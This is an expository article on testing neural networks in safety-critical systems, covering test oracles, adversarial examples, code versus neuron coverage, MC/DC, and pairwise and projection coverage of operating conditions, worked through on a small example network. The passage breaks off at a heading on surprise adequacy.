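# Testing neural-network software: generating test cases, measuring test quality and connecting the stages of testing

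## What it means to test a neural network

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether its behaviour is acceptable. For most of the history of testing, a person had written the program, and a tester could compare each part of it with the requirement behind it. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Engineers nevertheless build neural networks into self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and medical devices, and the literature on testing them has grown quickly. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, selected 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on safety-critical control software alone.

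### How a network computes its output

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input (the brightness of each pixel, say), the output layer holds the answer, and the layers between them are the hidden layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies every value v from the previous layer by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b called the bias:

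u = b + w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + …

An activation function then turns u into the value that the neuron passes on. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive u unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so a neuron with a negative u contributes nothing to the next layer. Different inputs activate different neurons, and the network computes a different linear formula for each pattern of active neurons.

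Training sets the weights and biases. It runs the network on labelled examples, measures the mismatch between outputs and labels as a single number called the loss, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers influence the result only indirectly, through the training data, the input features and the architecture, as Pei, Cao and colleagues point out in *DeepXplore* (2017). If training finishes before the system goes into use, the weights stay fixed and the network behaves deterministically. Other systems keep learning in use, so their weights can change after a test and the result may no longer apply. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which Zhang and Li mention, combined both approaches.

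A network small enough to check by hand will do for most of the ideas in this field. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
- o = h1 − h2 − 2·h3

The answer is class 1 if o is positive and class 0 otherwise. Three inputs give these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | o | Class |
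|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| b = (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| c = (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

The difference h1 − h2 always equals x1 − x2, so as long as h3 is off, the network checks whether x1 is the larger input. Once the inputs add up to more than 1.5, h3 switches on and the output becomes 3 − x1 − 3·x2. This is why the network puts c in class 0 even though its x1 is larger than its x2. Whether this is a fault depends on what the network was for, which someone has to specify because it can't be determined from the weights.

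### Test cases, oracles and adversarial examples

SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025) reproduces a 2004 IEEE standard's definition of a test case as a set of test inputs, execution conditions and expected results developed for a particular objective. A later definition based on ISO 29119, in imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, adds preconditions, actions and postconditions. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, written for the car industry, compares three common definitions and does not choose between them because they are so similar. *A Structured Approach to Test Case Definition with an Exemplary Illustration* (2025) cites a review in which only 38 of 267 software testing papers formally defined a test case.

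The expected result is the hard part of testing a neural network. A tester can rarely write down in advance the right output for every photograph of a road, so it is more useful to think of a test case as an input together with an oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the output is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from what a tester does and observes to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict for some inputs. They contrast it with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which they think nobody can know except in trivial cases.

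The small network is one of the trivial cases. Suppose it is required to answer class 1 exactly when x1 is greater than x2. This requirement is a complete oracle, under which inputs a and b pass and c fails. The network is wrong on a triangle near the corner (1, 1), which takes up one twenty-fourth of all possible inputs, and right everywhere else. Under a different requirement, such as answering class 0 whenever both inputs are high, the same network would pass on c.

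Real perception tasks have no such one-sentence definition of the correct output, so testers usually rely on labels from people. Labeling by hand is slow and expensive, and people sometimes can't determine the right label. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without executing it.

Human judgement also enters the definition of an adversarial example, the kind of failure that much of the literature uses as its stand-in for a bug. In loose terms this is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the network gives a wrong output. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, make it exact. Take an input x on which the network and a human agree. A second input x′ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

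1. the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number d;
2. the human gives x′ the same label as x;
3. the network gives x′ a different label.

The term "adversarial" is historical, and an adversary need not be involved. One example is a picture of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a single pixel is changed.

The small network also has adversarial examples. At (0.9, 0.69) the output is 0.03, which gives class 1, as required. At (0.9, 0.71), 0.02 away, the output is −0.03 and the class flips, although x1 is still clearly the larger input. Here testers can use the requirement instead of a human to check the second condition, that both points should have the same label. Automated testing on images has no human to check this, so testers assume that any x′ close enough to x has the same label as x. This assumption works for tiny changes but becomes doubtful as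 d grows.

### Coverage in ordinary software

A test set is a collection of test cases that a tester runs together, and it may leave out things that should be tested. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what the tests should exercise. The coverage of a test set is the fraction of the listed things that it exercises.

In ordinary software the list usually comes from the code. Statement coverage lists every executable statement. Its value is easy to see in a program that misbehaves only when the input equals one particular number. Random inputs will almost never hit that number, but a coverage report will show that some line has never run, and a tester can go and look at it. It is still a weak criterion. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation software, give this fragment:

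- if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x
- if (z = 2) or (y > 1) then z := z + 1

The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 executes every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same input would produce the same result and the mistake would go unnoticed.

Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, is stricter and requires every decision to come out both true and false. For the decision "A or B", two tests are enough, one with A true and B false and the other with both false. But B is false in both tests, so the results would be the same if the decision were just "A".

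Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. A condition is one of the elementary true-or-false parts of a decision, and MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For "A or B" a third test, with A false and B true, is enough. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, work through a longer case, which with renamed variables is the decision "(p > 3 or q = 0) and r ≠ 4":

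| Test | p > 3 | q = 0 | r ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 alone give every condition and the decision both values, but all the conditions change at once, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes. Tests 3 and 4 differ only in the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third, again with different outcomes.

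MC/DC is attractive because it needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. For a decision with n inputs, it generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. The tutorial cites flight software from 1995 in which some expressions had 36 conditions or more. With 36 inputs, the minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. DO-178B, the aviation guidance of the time, therefore required MC/DC for the most critical class of software.

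In this tradition, coverage is used to measure tests, never to generate them. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and only then look at which code the tests missed. Missed code means that the tests are too thin or that the program contains something no requirement mentions. A tester who writes tests from the code instead can never discover that a required function is missing, because there is no code for that function. According to the official explanation they quote, code has been "exercised" only if it has run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

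### Why code coverage says little about a network

Here is the whole program for the small network, with the weights in a separate file:

```
for each hidden neuron j:
    v[j] = bias[j] + w[j,1]*x1 + w[j,2]*x2
    if v[j] < 0: v[j] = 0
o = k[1]*v[1] + k[2]*v[2] + k[3]*v[3]
class = 1 if o > 0 else 0
```

Input a alone executes every line. It also takes both branches of the check for negative values, because h1 gets a positive sum and the other two neurons get negative ones. Adding input b makes the last line produce both classes, which completes branch coverage. Each decision here has a single condition, so MC/DC is the same as branch coverage. The two tests therefore reach 100 per cent on all three measures and both pass, but h3 stays at zero in both and neither input falls in the faulty triangle.

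Networks of realistic size behave the same way. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, for tasks from digit recognition to steering, and measured line coverage of the Python code. Coverage reached 100 per cent for every network, and for most of them a single input was enough. The same ten inputs pushed only between 0.3 and 33.1 per cent of the neurons above a chosen activation level, a share known as neuron coverage. Line coverage is plainly useless as a guide to when testing may stop, while the value of neuron coverage is much disputed.

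More fundamentally, no line of the program states what the network should do. In conventional flight software, an engineer can point to a line and name its requirement. The lines above would be the same for a network that compares two numbers and for one that spots tumours, given larger arrays. Setting k[3] to 0 would repair the small network completely without changing the code. Sun and colleagues note that a network's control flow, the order in which the program's statements run, does not capture the knowledge acquired in training. Any useful list of things to cover must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the neurons and their values or the kinds of input the system will receive.

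### The stages of testing

So far the object under test has been a network on its own. In a safety-critical project it is only one of several, and they appear in roughly this order:

| Stage | Object under test | A fault that can appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The collected inputs and their labels | A mislabelled pedestrian; no pictures taken at night |
| Trained network | The network alone, on stored inputs | The wrong class for input c |
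| Converted network | The same network after its adaptation to the target computer | An output that differs from the original's |
| Integrated software | The network with the code that feeds it and uses its outputs | Colour channels in the wrong order |
| Closed-loop simulation | The software in control of a simulated vehicle | Small steering errors that add up |
| Physical trials | The real vehicle, aircraft or train on a test site | Glare that the simulator did not reproduce |
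| Operation | The system in everyday use | A situation that nobody foresaw |

Published life cycles divide this sequence differently. The one that Zhang and Li cite has six phases: requirements, data, architecture, training, network testing and customer acceptance. It has no separate phase for conversion or simulation. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats data quality tests and model tests as specialist types, alongside the common types of software test.

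The middle stages have a longer history in conventional control engineering. Arrieta (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, describes the usual sequence of tests for controllers designed in the modelling tool Simulink. Engineers first test a model of the controller against a simulated physical process, using floating-point arithmetic, and keep the results as reference values. They then replace the model with generated code that uses the coarser fixed-point arithmetic of the real processor. Next they may run the compiled code on that processor, mainly to catch faults introduced by the compiler. Finally they install it in the electronic control unit with its drivers and operating system, and test it in real time against an emulated process, where a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. This sequence was not designed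 for neural networks, and it differs from the table in that the simulated process is in the loop from the first step.

The reference values are still useful for testing the converted network, though, because conversion can change what a network does. Suppose the target computer for the small network stores hidden values to one decimal place. At (0.9, 0.69) the exact values are h1 = 0.21 and h3 = 0.09, which give an output of 0.03 and class 1. After rounding they are 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is exactly 0 and the answer becomes class 0. The converted network fails a test case that the trained network passes, even though both have the same weights and code.

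In Arrieta's experience with industrial partners, engineers run test cases several times at every level because the models and the surrounding software keep changing. Engineers can easily rerun a stored photograph on a retrained or converted network, but they cannot use it unchanged in closed-loop simulation, where the network's earlier outputs help determine what the camera shows next.

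## Deriving test conditions from requirements and operating conditions

A one-sentence requirement was enough to test the small network, but "Detect pedestrians in city traffic, day and night, in all weathers" is too vague to run as a test. It doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is, how much of the body a parked van hides or whether the road is wet enough to reflect the headlights. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) lists the difficulty of writing a thorough specification among the main obstacles to proving a perception function correct, and argues that the specification alone cannot guide the tests.

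Testers start from the operating conditions, the situations in which the system should work, which vehicle standards call the operational design domain. They describe these situations by factors, such as the weather, each with a short list of values. They rule out combinations of values that cannot occur, decide which of the others the tests must contain, count what the existing data contain, and collect or create the rest. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) describes a similar route for whole driving scenarios, which engineers sketch early and make more concrete during development until they can derive test cases from them.

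For pedestrian detection, a first list might look like this:

- Light: day, dusk, lit night, unlit night
- Weather: clear, rain, snow, fog
- Pedestrian: adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle
- Distance: 10, 20, 40 or 80 metres
- Hidden part of the body: none, a quarter, half, three quarters

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers have to divide continuous factors such as distance into a finite set of values. In doing so, they assume that the network behaves much the same at 12 metres as at 10. Software engineers call the inputs that share a value an equivalence class. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) notes that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends analysing these classes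 to derive test cases.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and every further factor of this size multiplies the number by four. Pairwise testing asks for much less: for any two factors, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test. Five factors form ten pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 in all. A single test covers ten of them at once, so 16 tests are enough if no test repeats a pair. These 16 manage it:

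| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Distance | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | adult | 10 m | none |
| 2 | day | rain | child | 40 m | three quarters |
| 3 | day | snow | wheelchair | 80 m | a quarter |
| 4 | day | fog | bicycle | 20 m | half |
| 5 | dusk | clear | child | 20 m | a quarter |
| 6 | dusk | rain | adult | 80 m | half |
| 7 | dusk | snow | bicycle | 40 m | none |
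| 8 | dusk | fog | wheelchair | 10 m | three quarters |
| 9 | lit night | clear | wheelchair | 40 m | half |
| 10 | lit night | rain | bicycle | 10 m | a quarter |
| 11 | lit night | snow | adult | 20 m | three quarters |
| 12 | lit night | fog | child | 80 m | none |
| 13 | unlit night | clear | bicycle | 80 m | three quarters |
| 14 | unlit night | rain | wheelchair | 20 m | none |
| 15 | unlit night | snow | child | 10 m | half |
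| 16 | unlit night | fog | adult | 40 m | a quarter |

In any two columns, each of the 16 possible combinations appears exactly once. A smaller set would miss some combinations, because light and weather alone have 16.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the method at Bosch to a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car. They used ten factors, including the time of day, the state of the road and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, whose values can be combined in 11,520 ways. PICT, an open-source tool, covered every pair of values with 21 tests. Covering every combination of three values took 73 tests, and covering every combination of eight took 4,393.

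Tests can also be chosen at random, to imitate untargeted driving. In the experiment, 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually covered every pair. Either way, the tests are only descriptions at this point, and someone still has to render each one in a simulator or film it.

### Impossible and rare combinations

Suppose the fog in the pedestrian example hides everything beyond 50 metres, so a pedestrian at 80 metres can't be seen or labelled. This rule removes 64 of the 1,024 combinations but only one of the 160 pairs. It also makes test 12 impossible. Deleting that test would lose nine possible pairs, because no other test contains them. Two replacement tests recover these pairs. Both keep the child and the lit night from test 12, but one uses fog at 20 metres and the other uses clear weather at 80 metres. The set now has 17 tests.

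The Bosch model contained a similar rule, that wet and icy roads always reflect light. It removed a fifth of all combinations but only two of 323 pairs. Gladisch and colleagues invented the rule as an illustration, but in a real project somebody would have to check it carefully. If testers wrongly declare a combination impossible, it is no longer among those they have to cover, and coverage can reach 100 per cent without anyone testing it.

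Rare combinations of conditions are a separate problem because a collection of pictures may contain no examples of them. If one picture in 100 shows fog and, independently, one in 20 shows an unlit road, only one in 2,000 shows both. A collection of 2,000 pictures then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no picture of an unlit road in fog.

Testers can find such gaps by counting the pairs in a data set they already have. Gladisch and colleagues did this for Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. It lacks detailed descriptions of the conditions, so they treated each of the 34 kinds of object labelled in the pictures as a factor with two values, present or absent. The 2,307 training pictures contained 89.8 per cent of the 2,244 possible pairs of values and the 464 validation pictures contained 82.9 per cent, although 13 well-chosen pictures could have covered all of them. Many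 of the gaps were uninteresting, such as those caused by the label for the camera car having the same value in every picture. A more useful finding was that the validation pictures contained no tunnel.

Pairwise coverage counts a pair as done after one picture, however dangerous the situation is. Projection coverage, which Cheng and colleagues propose, lets testers ask for more. They give each value a weight, and a combination needs as many pictures as the product of its weights. For a chosen number k of factors:

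coverage = sum of min(pictures present, pictures required) ÷ sum of pictures required

Both sums run over all possible combinations of values of any k factors. A "projection" keeps k factors of a picture's description and ignores the rest. With k = 2 and all weights equal to 1, the formula gives ordinary pairwise coverage.

If fog and unlit night each have a weight of 3 in the pedestrian example, and the rule about fog is left out, fog on an unlit road needs nine pictures and every other pair with one of these two values needs three. The total required across all pairs rises from 160 to 228. The 16 tests still supply one picture per pair, so their coverage falls from 100 to 70 per cent.

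The totals stay manageable as long as k is small. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 conditions with three values each, which have about 3.5 billion combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.) They also built a tool that looks for the scenario that would raise coverage most and passes it to a driving simulator. In an example with six conditions and five existing pictures, six new pictures were enough to cover every pair except an impossible one, a car in the second lane of a single-lane road.

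Someone has to filter such a tool's suggestions. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives the example of sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, a suggestion that would raise coverage.

### What pairwise coverage misses

Suppose a network misses children in fog on unlit roads but detects everyone else. It passes all 16 tests because the only test with fog on an unlit road, test 16, has an adult pedestrian. This example has 640 combinations of three values, and the 16 tests cover 160 of them. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests.

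The argument for testing combinations of no more than two factors is empirical. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors came from one factor or from two together, and *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) relies on the finding that most software failures involve few parameters. This evidence comes from conventional programs, where a fault is often in a branch that depends on one or two variables, and it doesn't necessarily apply to a network that computes its answer from all the pixels at once. Gannamaneni, in *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, warns that weak performance may come from location, contrast and occlusion acting together, and that it is hard to tell which of them matters.

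The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the conditions into factors. If they merged light and weather into one factor with 16 values, pairwise coverage would need at least 64 tests, and the network that misses children in fog on unlit roads would fail one of them. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes the same point about systems that answer questions about pictures. If the picture variant and the text variant are each a single factor, testers must try every combination of the two. Splitting each into a family and a level allows fewer tests but weakens the guarantee. A report of "100 per cent pairwise coverage" therefore means little without the list of factors.

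Even a test set that covers every combination can miss a fault inside an equivalence class. Splitting both inputs of the small network from earlier at 0.5 gives four combinations. All the wrong answers lie where both inputs are high, but they fill only a sixth of that class, so one random test per class misses the fault five times out of six. With nine random tests in that class, as two weights of 3 would require, the chance of missing it falls to 19 per cent. One passed test is very weak evidence about the rest of its class, which is a better reason for using weights than the rarity of a condition.

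### Features learned from data

*Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, uses a second neural network to find the factors, which people chose in the methods described so far. (Some later papers call the measure Input Domain Coverage.) The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. Ideally, each number tracks one feature of the inputs, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. Testers can then divide each number's range into intervals and count combinations as before. Five numbers with four intervals each would again give 160 pairs.

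This saves testers from writing the list of factors by hand. The count also doesn't depend on the network under test, so it remains valid after retraining, unlike a count of neuron combinations. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) stresses this advantage for a similar measure, Manifold Combination Coverage. In Byun's experiments, test sets built with this measure were about as effective as those built with structural coverage, which counts neurons or other parts inside the network, and the measurement took much less computation. Matching structural coverage is a modest success, because the value of structural coverage is itself disputed.

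Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that Input Domain Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This claim comes from their summary of earlier measures, not from their own experiments.

An autoencoder cannot supply conditions that its training data lack. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes a method for assessing test sets, explains that the measure counts only inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. If those data contain no fog, nothing leads the autoencoder to learn a feature for it, and foggy test pictures may not count at all. Learned features are also harder to act on than named factors. A tester who lacks pictures of fog at night can take some on a foggy night, but can't tell from a missing interval of feature 7 what to photograph. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola,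 McDaniel and colleagues generate inputs directly from combinations of learned features, so testers don't have to take new pictures.

### Collecting data that expose defects

A test set can cover its list very well and still be too easy. Sahu and Carlan therefore borrow an idea from conventional software testing, where a good test case is one that has the potential to reveal a defect. Their procedure has four steps:

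1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as projection coverage, and name the kind of defect it addresses.
2. Measure the test set, and collect new data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Run the network on the new data and check whether its performance gets worse, which suggests that the additions are hard enough to be useful.
4. Repeat with another measure, to find other kinds of defect.

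Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that marks railway tracks in pictures. Of 714 possible pairs of labels, 712 appeared in the data, a coverage of 99.71 per cent. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so fog was missing. When they added artificial fog to the test pictures, the network's mean intersection over union fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. This score is the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, averaged over the classes of object. They also added artificial snow to pictures of stop signs, and the share of signs that a recognition network missed rose from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent.

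These effects are large, but image processing produced them, because Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect new pictures. The results therefore don't show how the networks would perform in real fog and snow. In the third step, Sahu and Carlan altered the stop-sign pictures further, until they triggered patterns of neuron activity that the test set lacked, and the network then missed 98.33 per cent of the signs. That could be a serious defect, or the pictures may no longer have looked like anything on a road. Sahu and Carlan ask testers to check whether adversarial examples could occur under the operating conditions. The third step needs the same check, because otherwise the procedure accepts any picture that is distorted enough.

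The results should then support an argument that the test data are adequate. In AMLAS, a published guide to assuring machine learning, this argument is part of the wider safety argument.

### Different purposes need different test sets

A test set with extra foggy pictures is good for finding faults but gives a misleading estimate of how often the network fails in use. Suppose a network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 30 per cent in fog, and one pedestrian in a hundred appears in fog. In use it misses about 1.3 per cent. In the 16-test design a quarter of the tests have fog, so the expected share of misses is about 8 per cent. Adding more foggy pictures would raise that share even if the network stayed the same.

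Abrecht and colleagues argued in a 2021 review of perception testing for automated driving that different test purposes need different test sets. Heinzemann, in *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, states the conclusion as "several diverse test sets with specific test purposes". In practice this could mean one set that mirrors everyday driving, another that covers the combinations, and a small one for each known hazard. Each set would have separate results, because a single average over all of them would be hard to interpret. For the combinations, Gladisch and colleagues care about the result of each test rather than an average, because in a safety-critical system a single failure may be worth investigating.

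### Whether the list of factors is complete

These counts can't reveal a factor or value that nobody listed. The railway pictures reached 99.71 per cent although none of them showed fog. In the Bosch scene, the factor for the road user's pose can be pedestrian, jogger or cyclist, and someone pushing a bicycle doesn't clearly fit any of these values. To show what is at stake, Gauerhof cites a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing her bicycle.

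Sahu and Carlan describe CV-HAZOP, one systematic way to look for omitted test conditions. Testers go through the system's physical and operational parameters and combine each with guide words such as "more". For example, applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects as a condition to test. The work on *test data for dependable computer vision applications* used a list of visual hazards in this way to design WildDash, a public set of difficult road scenes. This kind of search is more thorough than brainstorming, but testers must still recognise what each combination could mean on a road.

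If a network passes most tests in a class but its failures there look alike, some unlisted factor probably separates the failed tests from the rest. Sahu and Carlan also recommend monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs while the system is in use, so that engineers can add those inputs to the next test set.

Adding a factor late does not always require many new tests. Gladisch and colleagues had a model of roads and lanes with 15 factors, for which 420 tests covered every pair of values. They then added road friction, with four values. The addition required 63 new tests if all the old ones had been run at normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random in them. This is a good reason to let conditions vary during data collection, even before anyone has listed them, and to record as much as possible about each picture.

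These methods improve a list of conditions but don't prove that it is complete, and even a complete list would become outdated. Gauerhof points out that an automated vehicle's environment changes over time, and proposes that engineers keep refining the specification during development. For example, a list of road users written in 2015 would probably have left out people on electric scooters, and few reviewers would have objected at the time.

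## Measuring how much of the network a test set exercises

A test set can cover every combination of weather and lighting while some neurons in the network never switch on. Structural coverage is meant to expose such gaps. A structural criterion lists neurons, ranges of their outputs or combinations of neurons, and testers count how many of these the tests have exercised. They record the neurons' outputs during each test, so they need access to the network's internals.

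*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods, the earliest from 2017. Researchers use coverage to judge a test set, as aviation engineers do, and also to guide the generation of new inputs and choose which inputs to label.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the simplest of these measures. Testers choose a threshold t and compute:

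neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t in at least one test ÷ all neurons

In the small network, with t = 0, input a switches on h1 and input b switches on h2, so together they reach 2/3 coverage. Adding input c switches on h3 and raises coverage to 3/3. With t = 0.25, coverage stays at 2/3 because c gives h3 a value of only 0.2. With t = 0.5, no test set can reach 3/3, because h3 is at most 0.5 when both of the network's input values are between 0 and 1.

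A test set can reach full neuron coverage without including a test that fails. Input a and the point (0.8, 0.95) together activate all three neurons, and the network classifies both correctly.

Large networks have the same problem with thresholds. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) used ResNet50, a common image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With a threshold of 0.2, the training pictures alone brought neuron coverage to 100 per cent, so no further test could raise it.

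### Comparing outputs with the training data

*DeepGauge* (2018), by Lei Ma and colleagues, proposed several finer measures. Three of them start from the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections, while the other two look outside it:

- k-multisection coverage = sections reached by at least one test ÷ (k × number of neurons)
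- boundary coverage = regions reached below or above the training ranges ÷ (2 × number of neurons)
- strong activation coverage = neurons that exceed their training maximum in at least one test ÷ number of neurons

Suppose that in training h1 and h2 ranged from 0 to 0.8 and h3 only from 0 to 0.1, because few training points had two high inputs. With k = 4 there are 12 sections, and inputs a and b reach five of them. Input c reaches no new sections, because its value for h3 is outside the training range and its other two values are in sections already covered. But it raises boundary coverage from 0 to 1/6 and strong activation coverage from 0 to 1/3.

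A ReLU neuron that output 0 for some training input has a recorded minimum of 0, and no test can make it output less. If all neurons are like this, boundary coverage can't exceed 50 per cent and is exactly half of strong activation coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, report figures for the steering network Dave-2 that fit this pattern, such as 5.29 per cent boundary coverage and 10.58 per cent strong activation coverage for the same tests. A boundary coverage of 40 per cent may therefore be close to the maximum.

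k-multisection coverage is also useless for ranking individual tests. One test reaches at most one section per neuron, so its coverage is at most 1/k, and *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests get the same value.

Published definitions also differ. Sun and colleagues count a neuron towards multisection coverage only once the tests have reached all of its sections, so a and b score 0 out of 3 instead of 5 out of 12. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with its formula.

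### The most active neurons

Top-k coverage needs no training data. It is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

top-k coverage = neurons in their layer's top k for at least one test ÷ all neurons

With k = 1, inputs a, b and c each have a different most active neuron, so together they cover 3/3. With k = 2, ties can inflate coverage. Under the rule in *DeepGini*, a neuron counts as covered if its output is at least the k-th highest in the layer. Input a gives 0.7, 0 and 0, so the two zeros tie for second-highest and all three neurons count. This one test reaches full coverage even though two of the neurons are off.

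*DeepGauge* also counts top-k patterns. An input's pattern is the full set of the k most active neurons in every layer. Ten layers of 100 neurons each allow 10²⁰ patterns even with k = 1. When Yuan and colleagues set k to 10 for ResNet50, each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures produced a new pattern. So did each of 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 pictures, so in both cases the pattern count was simply the number of pictures.

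### Pairs of neurons, after MC/DC

Sun and colleagues carry MC/DC over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions. They compare two tests at a time. A neuron has a positive sign if its sum u, before the activation function, is at least 0, and a negative sign otherwise. Either the sign or only the value can change at each end of a pair of neurons, which gives four criteria. All four can be met in the small network, with the output o as the decision:

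| Criterion | Hidden neurons | Output | Example | Change in o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron changes sign | Changes sign | a and c, for h3 | 0.7 to −0.3 |
| Value-sign | None changes sign, but the chosen one changes value | Changes sign | (0.9, 0.69) and (0.9, 0.71), for h3 | 0.03 to −0.03 |
| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron changes sign | Keeps its sign but changes value | (1, 0.6) and a, for h3 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
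| Value-value | None changes sign, but the chosen one changes value | Keeps its sign but changes value | (0.6, 0.5) and a, for h1 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

For each criterion, coverage is the fraction of neuron pairs in adjacent layers that at least one pair of tests covers. Testers must decide how large a change in value must be to count. Sun and colleagues required the decision's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and they call these choices experimental. They also let testers group several neurons into one "feature" and count pairs of features.

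Sign-sign coverage isolates a neuron's effect less well than MC/DC isolates a condition's. Between a and c, only h3 changes sign, but h1 also falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the class changes only because both values change. If h3 had risen to 0.2 while h1 stayed at 0.7, the output would have been 0.3. If h1 had fallen while h3 stayed off, the output would have been 0.1. Both outputs would still give class 1.

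Some pairs are also nearly impossible to cover. The sums behind h1 and h2 are exact opposites, so these neurons change sign together unless one of the two tests has x1 exactly equal to x2. Random tests will almost never include such a point. Without one, sign-sign coverage of the three hidden-to-output pairs stays at 1/3, no matter how many tests a tester runs.

Pairs also far outnumber neurons. One network in the study, which recognises handwritten digits, has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, making 152 neurons but 2,860 pairs between adjacent layers. Sun and colleagues generated tests for sign-sign coverage and reached between 86.7 and 100 per cent on ten networks of roughly this size. Yuan and colleagues left the criterion out of their comparison because they found it computationally infeasible for modern networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

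The extra work does produce a stricter test set. If two tests cover a pair by the sign-sign criterion, the second neuron of the pair must be on in one of them, so covering every pair also gives full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Safety coverage is stricter still, requiring one test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. The small network has four such patterns, apart from ties, and inputs a, b and c cover three of them. The faulty triangle fills two thirds of the pattern in which h1 and h3 are on, so one random test per pattern would find the fault two times out of three, compared with one in six when both inputs are split at 0.5. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 152 neurons is more than 10⁴⁵.

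### Surprise

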